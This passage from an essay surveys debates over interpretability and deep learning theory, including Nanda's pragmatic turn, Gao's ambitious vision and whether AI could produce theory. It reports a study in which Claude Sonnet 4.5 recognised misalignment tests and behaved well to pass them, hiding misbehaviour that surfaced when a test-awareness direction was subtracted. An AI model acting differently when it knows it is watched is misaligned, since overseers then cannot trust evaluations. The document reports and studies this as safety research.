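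In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) responds to such arguments by saying that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because people designed them and they are closed, deterministic systems. He notes that biologists haven't given up on understanding living things. That is a good reason to keep trying, but researchers have had complete access to their networks from the beginning, and it hasn't been enough to understand them.

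*The limited upside of interpretability* raises a different obstacle. An advanced AI system interacting with its surroundings may be *computationally irreducible*, meaning that there is no faster way to predict what it will do than to run it. Even then, a coarser model might reliably predict some things about it. Nobody can forecast the weather in Paris for a particular day next year, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Similarly, OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's average loss but not its answers.

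The pressure of a gas is another predictable average, but Lillicrap and Kording consider the comparison with gases misleading for brains. Gas atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. The units of a trained network also differ from one another. But Lillicrap and Kording object to a summary of the computation that could still do the task, and a theory that predicts the loss curve doesn't need to do the task. They recommend studying how brains and networks learn rather than what they end up containing, which is close to what Simon and colleagues propose.

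A theory of averages therefore looks attainable, and parts of it already exist, but it is much less clear which quantities it could cover. The reader who argued for a theory of data pointed out that nearly everything behaves like a gas under the right conditions, but that a piece of metal's breaking strength can depend on its particular details. A model's average loss behaves like the pressure of a gas. Nobody knows whether the rate at which a model deceives people does too, or instead depends on details that differ between models.

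### Full or partial explanation

Interpretability researchers have responded to these difficulties in different ways. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, which had found that a linear probe beat its sparse autoencoders, has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Nanda presented the change in a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. According to the team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, progress toward full explanation, including the team's own, had been disappointing. The errors in sparse autoencoders showed no sign of going away. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts often compensate, which makes the result hard to interpret. Models now also work through long series of steps with outside tools, and this process is much harder to trace than a single answer.

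The team now picks a concrete task, tries the simplest method first, and judges research by whether it helps with the task. In its main example, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behavior, and the rate unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing the tests, and it behaved well to pass them. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activity associated with recognizing a test, the rate rose to about 8%. This direction, calculated from a single pair of contrasting prompts, worked better than directions from sparse autoencoders.

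This was a success for partial understanding, because the ordinary test had given a false result. But the subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so the true rate could be higher than 8%. Some of the misbehavior may also have been a side effect of the intervention, which the team acknowledges is generally hard to rule out.

Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, defends the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares full understanding to watching each step of a program in a debugger rather than guessing from a few printed messages. Developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when a new kind of model will break it. Gao also thinks progress is measurable. A circuit published in 2022 for one simple behavior contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. His team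 can now explain behaviors of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but only in specially trained models. He concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests devised so far, and that full understanding may be impossible.

One reader replied that such a theory is impossible because the world is very detailed, models absorb much of that detail, and no person could hold it all in mind. Answering even one question about a model with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model changes the answer. Gross and colleagues met this problem in their one-layer networks, where small unexplained errors could ruin a proof. The reader added that researchers who settle for answers that are well supported but not certain are doing much the same thing as Nanda's team.

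The disagreement is therefore partly about how long to wait. Nanda's team wants results within about ten years and gives extra weight to the next two to five. Another reader thought that full explanation might take ten years and a lot of AI labor. This reader still considered it worth pursuing because it might keep working longer than partial methods once developers train against them.

### Will AI systems produce the theory?

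In April 2026 Simon and colleagues thought it unlikely that AI systems working alone would suddenly solve deep learning theory. They expected the breakthroughs to come from scientists working with AI. Chan found this the weakest of their replies to skeptics, largely because he considers existing theory less useful than they do, and its usefulness is part of their case for continuing.

AI systems are well placed to help develop a theory, since they can already prove difficult theorems and experiments on small networks take little compute. A system could propose a formula, train a few hundred networks to test it, and keep the formula only if it predicted the results. This would be like Karpathy's autoresearch, but with accurate predictions as the goal instead of a lower loss. If the system tried thousands of formulas, some would fit by luck, so researchers would have to test the ones it kept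 on new architectures and data.

A computer can check that a proof's conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true of a real network, so even a fully checked proof would not be enough by itself. In the usual derivation of muP, for example, the conclusion follows from an assumption that stops holding early in training. Nobody has yet written down a statement to prove for several of the open problems that Simon and colleagues list, such as how to define a feature and in what sense two models have learned similar representations. An AI system would first have to find good definitions, and people would have to judge them by what they help predict.

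People could still use a result whose proof they couldn't follow. A developer can measure two properties of a text and calculate its scaling exponent without knowing where the formula comes from. To rely on a guarantee, people only need to understand the statement and trust the program that checked the proof. The Alignment Research Center's plans already allow for explanations that only a computer can read.

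Such a proof would be less helpful when the result stopped working. Kosson and colleagues could explain why muP needs a particular kind of weight decay because they could read its derivation and check each assumption against measurements. If nobody could read the derivation, developers would know only that the rule had failed, and they would have to go back to testing alternatives or ask an AI system for another rule.

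Lillicrap and Kording suggested in 2019 that a superhuman AI might understand trained networks that people never could. Such a system could use its understanding to design better models, but its developers might still not know how those models worked. They could test the system's predictions, as they now test models, but passing those tests would leave the same doubts about rare failures and untested situations. Simon and colleagues cite this problem as a reason to want a theory that people can understand, since the alternative is to trust AI systems to police themselves.
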